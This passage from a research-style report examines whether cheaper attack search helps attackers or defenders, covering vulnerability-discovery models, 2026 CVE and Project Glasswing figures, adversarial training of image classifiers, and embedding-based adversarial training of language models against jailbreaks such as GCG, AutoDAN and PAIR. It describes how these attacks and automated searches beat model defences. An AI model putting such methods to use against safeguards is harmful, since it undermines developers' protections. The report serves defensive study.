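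Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, since perfect robustness is unrealistic. Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. Whichever standard is right, cheaper search weakens defences that rely on attacks being expensive to find. Suppose an attack is worth $1,000 to a criminal and costs $5,000 to find. A tenfold price cut reduces the cost to $500, which makes the search profitable.

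The one-hole argument is weakest where a developer can close a whole class of holes at once. Anderson cites a new compiler that removes every bug of a common type. Narisetty and colleagues point to SQL injection, in which attackers hide database commands in ordinary input. Developers tried to recognise malicious input and failed, then dealt with the problem by separating commands from data. Progent applies a similar idea to AI agents by having a program outside the model check every action against a set of permissions, whatever text the model has read.

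Narisetty and colleagues, who work at the security startup LaunchSafe, tested Progent on an agent running a small Qwen model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They tried only one such attack, but the stronger automated search in *AutoDojo* reached only 7.7% against Progent, compared with 5.1% for the best earlier attack. Against undefended agents, the same search added 29 percentage points. But permissions restrict only an agent's actions, so they do not help against a jailbreak, where the harm is in the text the model writes.

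## The case that it depends on how much has already been searched

Cheaper search may help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that several kinds of conflict follow this pattern as both sides invest more, and they call it offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. When little has been searched, the two sides mostly find different weaknesses, so more searching gives the attacker more weaknesses that the defender has missed. Once the defender has found nearly all the weaknesses, more searching mostly removes the ones that are left.

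### Walls, armies and software flaws

If a country builds a wall along only half of its border, an invader can go around it. Doubling the length closes the gap, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not cover the border with Belgium. Germany's invasion plan in the Second World War depended on that gap, and cost seems to have been an important reason France left it open. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France's defence would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

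Their model of a ground invasion has a front with ten points, and neither side can usefully put more than one unit of troops at any of them. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength to break through at a point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends everything to one point, meets a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 units through. If each side has two or three units, 1.2 units get through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, and the attack fails everywhere.

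The same thing happens with zero-days in software. Let $N$ be the number of flaws in a program, and let $A$ and $D$ be the numbers that the attacker and defender can afford to find. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is

$$E[S]=\min(N,A)\times\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

The number of zero-days an attacker can expect is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. To expect a single zero-day, the attacker has to find only two flaws if the defender has found five, but all ten if the defender has found nine.

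The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship under missile attack can do this, because its interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough to stop every missile. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, then on average one missile in an attack of ten hits the ship, and ten in an attack of a hundred do, so more spending by both sides helps only the attacker.

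### A model with a hundred holes

The next model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an AI system has 100 holes, all equally hard to find. The developer and the attacker search independently with equal, fixed budgets, and the developer closes every hole it finds. Let $k$ measure how cheap search has become, so that $k=1$ today and $k=10$ after a tenfold price cut. Each side finds any given hole with probability $1-e^{-0.1k}$. The attacker can use a hole only if the developer has missed it, so the expected number of usable holes is

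$$U(k)=100\,(1-e^{-0.1k})\,e^{-0.1k}$$

The attacker's supply of usable holes is 8.6 at $k=1$, peaks at 25 near $k=6.9$, and falls to 4.7 at $k=30$. A sevenfold price cut therefore roughly triples it, but a thirtyfold cut nearly halves it.

The peak comes when each side finds half of the holes. At that point, the developer already knows about half of what the attacker finds. This suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the total number of holes. A further small price cut helps the attackers if the developer has already found fewer than half of the attacks that outsiders discover, and helps the developer if it has found more than half.

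An attacker who needs only one hole keeps the advantage for much longer. At $k=30$, the chance that at least one usable hole exists is still above 99%, and it doesn't drop below 5% until about $k=76$, when each side finds 99.95% of the holes. The fall from 25 usable holes to 4.7 matters if each hole stops working soon after someone uses it, because the attacker runs out sooner, but it matters much less if one undetected success is enough.

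### What breaks the pattern

Small changes to the assumptions can delay the decline in usable holes or prevent it altogether.

| Change to the model | $k=1$ | $k=7$ | $k=30$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 25.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Half the holes are 100 times harder to find | 4.4 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| There are 10,000 holes, each 100 times harder to find | 10.0 | 69 | 287 | 861 |
| The developer's search can never find 20 of the holes | 8.8 | 30.1 | 22.8 | 20.0 |
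| The developer repairs only half the holes it finds | 9.1 | 37.7 | 49.9 | 50.0 |

When half the holes are much harder to find, the number of holes the attacker can use peaks twice. It falls as the easy holes run out, then climbs back to 12.5 near $k=693$ as search becomes efficient enough to find the hard ones.

Real software flaws do vary this much. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested two popular fuzzers, which look for flaws by running software on huge numbers of random inputs. The tests covered almost 300 open-source programs and used more than four years of processor time. One flaw turned up within twenty seconds in every run on a single machine, and two others never turned up. To estimate the effect of adding machines, Böhme and Falk sped up the recorded runs, assuming that twice the machines would work exactly twice as fast. On that assumption, 512 machines could find in under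 a minute the flaws that took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding each additional flaw required multiplying the number of machines again.

In their example, Google stops finding new flaws with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million, and then finds and fixes five more. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then find at most another five, even with 250 million machines. A defender who searches first and spends heavily can therefore get far ahead.

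Their result implies that if every doubling of search adds about the same number of flaws, a price cut doesn't change how many usable flaws an attacker has against a defender with an equal budget. Neither the case for attackers nor the case for defenders predicts this. Together, the two sides search twice as much as the defender does alone, so the attacker's usable flaws are the ones that doubling adds, both before and after the price cut. Only the ratio between the budgets matters. A defender who searches 100 times as much as the attacker leaves about a seventieth as many usable flaws as one who only matches the attacker's search.

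This holds only while both sides use the same kind of tool. AISLE, a security vendor, argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that each better tool exposes flaws that earlier tools could not find, and that software is nowhere near running out of them. On that view, a cheaper version of an old search brings both sides closer to exhausting the flaws it can find, while a new kind of search gives them more to find. The attack methods that AI agents invented in the *Claudini* experiments exposed new flaws in MetaSecAlign in this way.

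A very large supply of holes also delays the peak. In the third row of the table, the attacker starts with about as many usable holes as in the original model, but the number keeps growing until about $k=693$. At $k=30$, neither the attacker nor the developer would see any sign that the number would eventually fall.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

The fourth row of the table concerns rediscovery. Cheaper search leaves the attacker with nearly all of the holes that only the attacker's methods can find. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, so fixing it does little to reduce the number of flaws available to the attacker. A 2017 RAND study of zero-days supports the claim that rediscovery is rare, and Garfinkel and Dafoe call it the most sophisticated analysis up to then, though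 not a conclusive one. In their own model, Rescorla's conclusion holds when both sides have searched little.

They also suggest that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, which would help defenders. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising as models improve, but gives no figure. The company used to wait 90 days before publishing a serious flaw it had reported to a software maintainer. From January 2027 it will wait 30 days, because it no longer expects such flaws to stay private for months.

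Finding the same attack twice helps only if the two searchers are on opposite sides. If an automated red team keeps finding the same attack, its count of successes overstates how many distinct vulnerabilities it has found.

### Search without repair

In the table's last row, the developer finds holes faster than it closes them. Suppose each side finds a share $p$ of all the holes, and the developer repairs a share $r$ of those it finds. The attacker then has $100p(1-rp)$ usable holes. If $r$ is one half or less, this number never falls as cheaper search raises $p$. When $p$ is close to 1, the developer would know about almost every hole and still leave at least half of them open.

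*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar objection to OD-scaling, that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. It points out that any attacker who invests something will have the advantage over a defender who invests nothing.

### Software in 2026

Searching for software flaws has become much easier since these models were written down. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026 (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The number of recorded flaws also rose. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries that year in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150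 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted search.

VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a steady share of recorded flaws, about 1.4%. At that rate, doubling the number of recorded flaws also doubles the number exploited, from 670 to roughly 1,400. The percentage is also hard to interpret. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not calculate it, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of recorded flaws without affecting how many attackers exploit.

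Google's threat researchers count far fewer exploited flaws, but their count is also rising. They found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). That is about two-thirds more per month. Over the same eight months, monthly disclosures of new flaws roughly doubled, from 5,045 to 10,740.

Google attributes the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers acting quickly on flaws that were already public. An AI research agent had found one of these flaws, in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the end of the first week. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the attacker gains nothing from a flaw once the defender finds it, because it is no longer a zero-day. In practice, attackers can still use the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch, and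 the defender's search can save them the work of finding it, because the announcement and the patch show them where to look.

Anthropic's public records show how slowly flaws can be fixed after they are found. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, the company and its partners use Claude models to look for flaws in important software. By 2 November, the project had listed 37,966 candidates, and outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they had checked, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic's ledger of individual reports listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed and 217 as fixed, about 4%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the project had added 11,813 candidates but only 15 fixes since 8 September.

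VulnCheck is a critic of the project, and the ledger probably understates the repairs because Anthropic updates it infrequently and in bulk. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed 629 patches by the end of November, or 12% of the 5,087. That is still far below the half needed in the holes model before cheaper search can start to help the defender.

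Human review is the bottleneck. As of October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. It then launched a free scanner that sends findings straight to maintainers, who have to check them. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of its reports. They had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine.

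The ledger also gives a rough indication of rediscovery. Entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending, though the sudden jump may partly reflect a bulk update. Duplicates make up 23% of the ledger's public entries, or 4% of all candidates. If these percentages measure how often separate searchers find the same flaw, both are below one half, the range where cheaper search helps attackers.

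A large stock of unrepaired flaws does not lead directly to attacks, though. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to discoveries by Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited so far.

### Where the comparison with language models fails

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can repair it much faster, because one update reaches every user. Attackers also don't get a patch to study. Rediscovery may be more common too, since the same attack often works on several models and both sides can use the same published search methods. These differences favour the developer, at least for closed models.

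But a language model's vulnerabilities aren't separate from one another the way software bugs often are. A programmer can often find the faulty code, change it and check that the flaw has gone. Training a model against a jailbreak makes it less likely to comply with that prompt and similar ones, but it may still comply occasionally or when the prompt is reworded, and it may start refusing harmless requests. The number of vulnerabilities that one round of training fixes depends on how well the training generalises.

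The developer also cannot check every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even a tiny fraction of them would be far too many to test. A developer can come close to full coverage only if each fix also blocks a huge number of attacks the developer has never seen. If fixes generalise that well, defending a model is like finishing the border wall. Otherwise, it is more like the missile case, and extra search on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

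Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. AI companies regularly retrain and replace their AI models, and each new version can have new flaws. The developer can rerun its old attacks on the new version, but it has to search from scratch for any flaw that only the new version has.

The overlap test could still be useful here. A developer could check how many of the jailbreaks that outsiders report it had already found, counting close variants as the same attack. Nasr and colleagues' searches beat nearly all of the defences they tested, so the developers of those defences had evidently found few of the attacks that mattered. In contrast, FAR.AI's fixed templates produced no cheap universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that their developers had already blocked most jailbreaks of that kind. The overlap may be much smaller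 for adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI's tests left out.

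## What cheaper attacks did for image classifiers

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers reduced the compute needed for adversarial training of image classifiers by cutting the attack search, the inner loop of training, from seven gradient steps per image to one. A public leaderboard shows how robust image classifiers have become since then.

Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Clean accuracy is the share of test images a model labels correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under attack.

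### Seven steps per image

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here $x^{t}$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. Mądry and colleagues started each attack from a random point within the limit and took seven steps of size 2. Their network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a stronger 20-step attack. The same design reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, but networks trained that way have almost no resistance to this kind of attack.

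Each weight update in adversarial training needed eight gradient computations instead of one. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a run took about four days on one graphics processor. An earlier team had used 128 processors to train on ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs.

When Mądry and colleagues attacked the same image from 100,000 random starting points, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps and ended at nearly the same value each time. This suggested that a longer search would add little and that a developer could shorten the attack without weakening it much.

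### Using one backward pass twice

Shafahi and colleagues found a way to get the attack almost for nothing. A backward pass works out how the loss depends on each layer of the network, from the last to the first. The gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels share most of that calculation, so one pass can produce both. Standard adversarial training computes them separately, while "free" training uses the same pass for both:

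1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images, and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Update the perturbation with the pixel gradient, and clip it to the limit.
4. Repeat on the same batch $m$ times, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

The repeats are necessary because one pass gives only one attack step. To keep the total computation constant, the developer divides the number of epochs by the number of repeats, $m$. Training then returns to each image fewer times, and clean accuracy falls as $m$ grows, from 91.5% with two repeats to 83.9% with ten.

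Free training with eight repeats took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. The resulting network had 46.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-trained network. On ImageNet, with pixel changes limited to 2 brightness steps, free training reached 43% robust accuracy in about two days on one workstation with four processors.

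Free training did not always match the robust accuracy of the slower method. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4, it reached 31.8%, compared with 36.3% for training on two-step PGD, which took about 3.5 times as long.

### One step from a random start

The separate attack that needs the least computation is the single gradient step that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014. Mądry and colleagues had found that, at larger pixel limits, training on this attack did not make models resistant to PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) got this training to work by starting the attack from a random point within the limit and taking one step of size 10. They tested every model with a 50-step attack with ten restarts.

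| Attack used in training | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no random start | 12.4 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step, random start | 12.2 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Free, eight repeats | 20.9 | 78.4% | 46.2% |
| PGD, seven steps | 68.8 | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The seven-step attack still gave the most robust model, by 4.6 points, but training took more than five times as long. On ImageNet, the one-step method matched free training's 43% in 12 hours instead of 52.

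A shorter run reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in just over six minutes. Mądry and colleagues' original code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, so the new method was about 780 times faster. Most of that speedup came from Wong and colleagues' use of a smaller network, a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With those changes, seven-step training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. The faster attack accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8.

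### Catastrophic overfitting

The 0.0% in the table is an example of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a one-step training run as this happened. The network grew more robust for about the first 22 passes over the data. Then, within a single pass, its accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy against the one-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with the training attack would have thought the model had suddenly become much more robust.

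The one-step attack follows the gradient at the original image, so it finds the worst change only if the gradient points in much the same direction everywhere within the pixel limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The two were almost parallel before the collapse (a cosine of 0.95) and almost perpendicular after it (0.05). The network still had harmful inputs close to every image, but the one-step attack could no longer find them by following the gradient.

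Wong and colleagues' simplest remedy was to run a five-step attack on one batch after each pass through the training data and stop training when accuracy against the attack collapsed. This produced a model with 38.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended early.

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it helped by making the average change to the image smaller. A plain step of size 7, with no randomness, worked about as well. The random start also stopped working once the pixel limit reached 10, and free training and two-step PGD collapsed at larger limits too. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises the network during training when gradients at nearby inputs point in different directions. It prevented the collapse even at a limit of 32, but made one-step training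 about three times slower.

Later methods have done better at large limits. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that at a limit of 12, one-step training has 0% robust accuracy with or without a random start, while two newer one-step methods reach 30% and 32%. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *SORA* (2026). For now, a developer who trains on an attack that takes little compute still has to run a stronger one now and then to check that the robustness is real.

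### Cheap tests and weak defences

Developers also need attacks for testing. Teams used to choose and tune their own, and a poorly chosen attack could make a weak defence look strong. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack to address this in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one that uses no gradients. A model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. The suite needs no tuning and takes about as much computation as the average evaluation it replaced.

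RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to published models. Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, a defence presented at the ICLR conference in 2020, has 93.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.26% robust accuracy. Three other defences on the list score below 1.4%. Adversarial training held up much better:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
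|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| One step, random start (Wong and colleagues) | 83.3% | 43.2% |
| Free (Shafahi and colleagues) | 86.1% | 41.5% |

All three scored a few points lower than in their own papers. The one-step model came within a point of the PGD model even though it is a smaller network.

A fixed set of attacks can still miss weaknesses. One model on RobustBench, which contains a component based on differential equations, had 71.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 64.2% once evaluators added attacks generated on the model it was built from. MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training, fell from 75.3% to 73.1% under an attack tailored to it. These losses are small compared with those of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

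Better attacks now find little that AutoAttack misses on well-trained image models. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a faster attack that broke more images than AutoAttack on every robust model tested. According to RobustBench, it lowered robust accuracy on the leading model for CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a 30-step attack that performed almost identically to AutoAttack with far fewer steps.

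### Where robustness stands in 2026

The highest reliable score for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench is 73.7%, by a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) with 93.7% clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 robust models from the leaderboard and found none newer than 2024, so the record may partly reflect a lack of new entries.

Harder tasks leave larger gaps between clean and robust accuracy. The leading CIFAR-100 model has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with a pixel limit of 4, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. Robust training also lowers clean accuracy. The robust models scored an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points lower, depending on the task, than ordinary models of the same or similar design.

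The rise from 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10 came largely from bigger networks and much more training data, not from attacks that needed less compute. The record model trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. The top models on the leaderboard commonly trained against ten-step attacks, although one-step training had been available since 2020.

To estimate how far this approach could go, the 2024 scaling study trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million images each. It then fitted the loss with a formula that, for perfect synthetic images, reduces to

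$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. More weights and images shrink the first two terms but not $E$. The fit implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance, also about 90% in the study, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

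Attacks that take less compute would not make that feasible. According to the study, a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Even if adversarial training took no more compute than ordinary training, the 3,000 years would only shrink to about 330.

Part of the gap to 100% comes from invalid images in the test. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the record model, and the team classed 727 as invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. The human sample was tiny, but the result suggests 100% is the wrong target for this test.

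### Who got the saving

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and seven-step training in the original code went through them 205 times. Counting each image separately, that is about 72 million attack steps, compared with 20 for an attacker trying to fool the finished model on one photograph. A one-step attack saves the developer about 61 million steps and the attacker at most 19. The attacker would also do worse with it, since Mądry and colleagues' model had 56.1% accuracy against a one-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. Nearly all of the saving therefore went to developers, and it mattered most to those who could not afford a large cluster.

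Cheaper attacks mainly gave defenders the same robustness for less money. Defenders could spend the savings on larger networks and more images, but the scaling study predicts slow returns from both. Finding an image classifier's weaknesses is not enough to fix them, whereas in the model with a hundred holes, finding a hole was enough to close it. PGD can find a damaging change to almost any training image, and the network can learn to resist it, yet networks still misclassify more than a quarter of new CIFAR-10 images under attack. The network also needs enough capacity to learn the task. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same label, and a cheaper attack would only have produced that result sooner.

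## Does training on embedding attacks protect against text attacks?

Developers of language models can speed up adversarial training by attacking the embeddings, the number vectors that stand for the words. This lets them follow the gradient, as with images, instead of testing thousands of word swaps. Customers of a closed model can't use these attacks because they can only type text, so developers would get nearly all of the saving if training on embedding attacks also protected against text attacks. In tests so far, this training has protected strongly against optimised suffixes such as GCG's, but much less against requests reworded in natural language.

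### What the shortcut saves

Each gradient step of an embedding attack needs one forward pass and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the step takes about as much computation as three forward passes. A GCG step with 128 candidate swaps needs the same gradient plus 128 forward passes to score the candidates, which is equivalent to about 131 forward passes, or about 44 times as much computation.

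The difference is larger for whole training runs. Xhonneux and colleagues compared their two embedding methods, CAT and CAPO, with R2D2, which runs GCG inside training with 512 candidates per step. R2D2 already saves computation by taking only five GCG steps per attack, where a full attack takes hundreds, and by building on saved attacks instead of starting from scratch. The table counts each forward or backward pass as one pass. The number of attacks and the search shares follow from Xhonneux and colleagues' formulas.

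| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Attacks per training run | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |
| Passes per training run | 165.6 million | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Share of passes spent on search | 99% | 53% | 83% |

R2D2 needed about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT, partly because it made ten times as many attacks as CAT.

The difference in money was much smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model, cost $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT. This is probably partly because a processor can score many of GCG's short candidates at once, whereas pass counts weight every pass equally. Running time also depends on the code. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one R2D2 update at 1,568 seconds on a single processor, which would make a full run about 870 processor-hours,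 while R2D2's developers reported 128.

Embedding attacks have already achieved much of the saving available from more efficient search. Search is only about half of CAT's computation, so cutting the computation it uses by another factor of ten would let a developer do 1.9 times as much training for the same money.

### How CAT and CAPO work

CAT stands for continuous adversarial training. Each training example contains a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $\hat{y}$ that an attacker would want, and a safe reply $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The program adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of every token in the request and improves these vectors over ten steps:

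$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the reply $\hat{y}$ to the request $x$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Every step makes the harmful reply more likely. Each $\delta_i$ has a length of at most $\epsilon$. For the 7-billion-parameter models, $\epsilon$ was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length.

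The program then updates the weights to reduce a loss with three terms:

$$\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\;-\;\underbrace{\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

The "toward" term makes the safe reply more likely under attack, and the "away" term makes the harmful one less likely. The "utility" term trains the model to give normal answers $y_u$ to ordinary requests $x_u$, with seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request. Without it, the model could reduce the loss by refusing everything. The away term causes a similar problem because it can keep falling as the harmful reply becomes less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs for the toward and away terms, below which a further decrease has almost no effect on the loss.

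CAPO does without the ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version, whose weights are $\theta_0$:

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

The value $h$ measures, in log-odds, how much more the new model favours the safe reply under attack than the original model did without an attack. Training minimises $(h-1/(2\beta))^2$. With $\beta=0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2, so the odds in favour of the safe reply should rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The loss increases on both sides of the target, so training stops increasing $h$ once it reaches 2.

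A variant called latent adversarial training (LAT) leaves the embeddings alone and perturbs the activations of the network's hidden layers.

### Results against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of an attack's success rate. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve a readable jailbreak. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10. The first three columns show attack success rates, and each cell gives the figure before and after training.

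| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 69.4% → 67.3% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 69.4% → 67.2% | 8.1 → 7.5 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 38.9% → 38.3% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 38.9% → 37.5% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
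| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 54.3% → 50.7% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 60.3% → 56.7% | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 43.2% → 43.0% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

GCG and AutoDAN rarely worked against any of the five models after training on embedding attacks. PAIR, which rewords the request, still succeeded against Mistral on most requests, and it worked as well against Phi after CAT as before. Against R2D2's version of Zephyr, GCG and AutoDAN had a 0% success rate and PAIR had a 60% success rate.

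The training worked because of the attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's training on Gemma and Phi without any attack, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on one model and rose by 2.5 on the other. On Gemma, a single attack step was enough to lower GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, though the model lost slightly more usefulness. Catastrophic overfitting, which can ruin one-step training on images, did not occur in that run.

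Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated this from only four models, all versions of Gemma.

### Why it might transfer

It isn't obvious why resistance to embedding attacks, which don't correspond to any text, should help against text attacks. Replacing a word typically moves its embedding much further than CAT's limit allows, and a GCG suffix adds new words, so most text attacks lie outside the region that CAT searches.

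*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves that the protection transfers in a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear steps. Each prompt contains $N$ worked examples and a query. Each example is a point $x_i$ with a label $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, and the model must predict the query's label. The hidden weights $w$ change between prompts, so the model must infer them from the examples.

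The model first multiplies every point by an embedding matrix. In training, the attacker may move each embedded point by up to $\epsilon$. In testing, a different attacker moves the last $M$ points by up to $\rho$ each before the model embeds them, which stands in for a suffix of $M$ tokens. Fu and Wang show that, up to constant factors, the trained model's error under the second attack is at most

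$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}+\text{a constant}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches points in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. Training with a larger $\epsilon$ makes the first term smaller. Training on embedding attacks therefore limits the damage that attacks on the original input can do.

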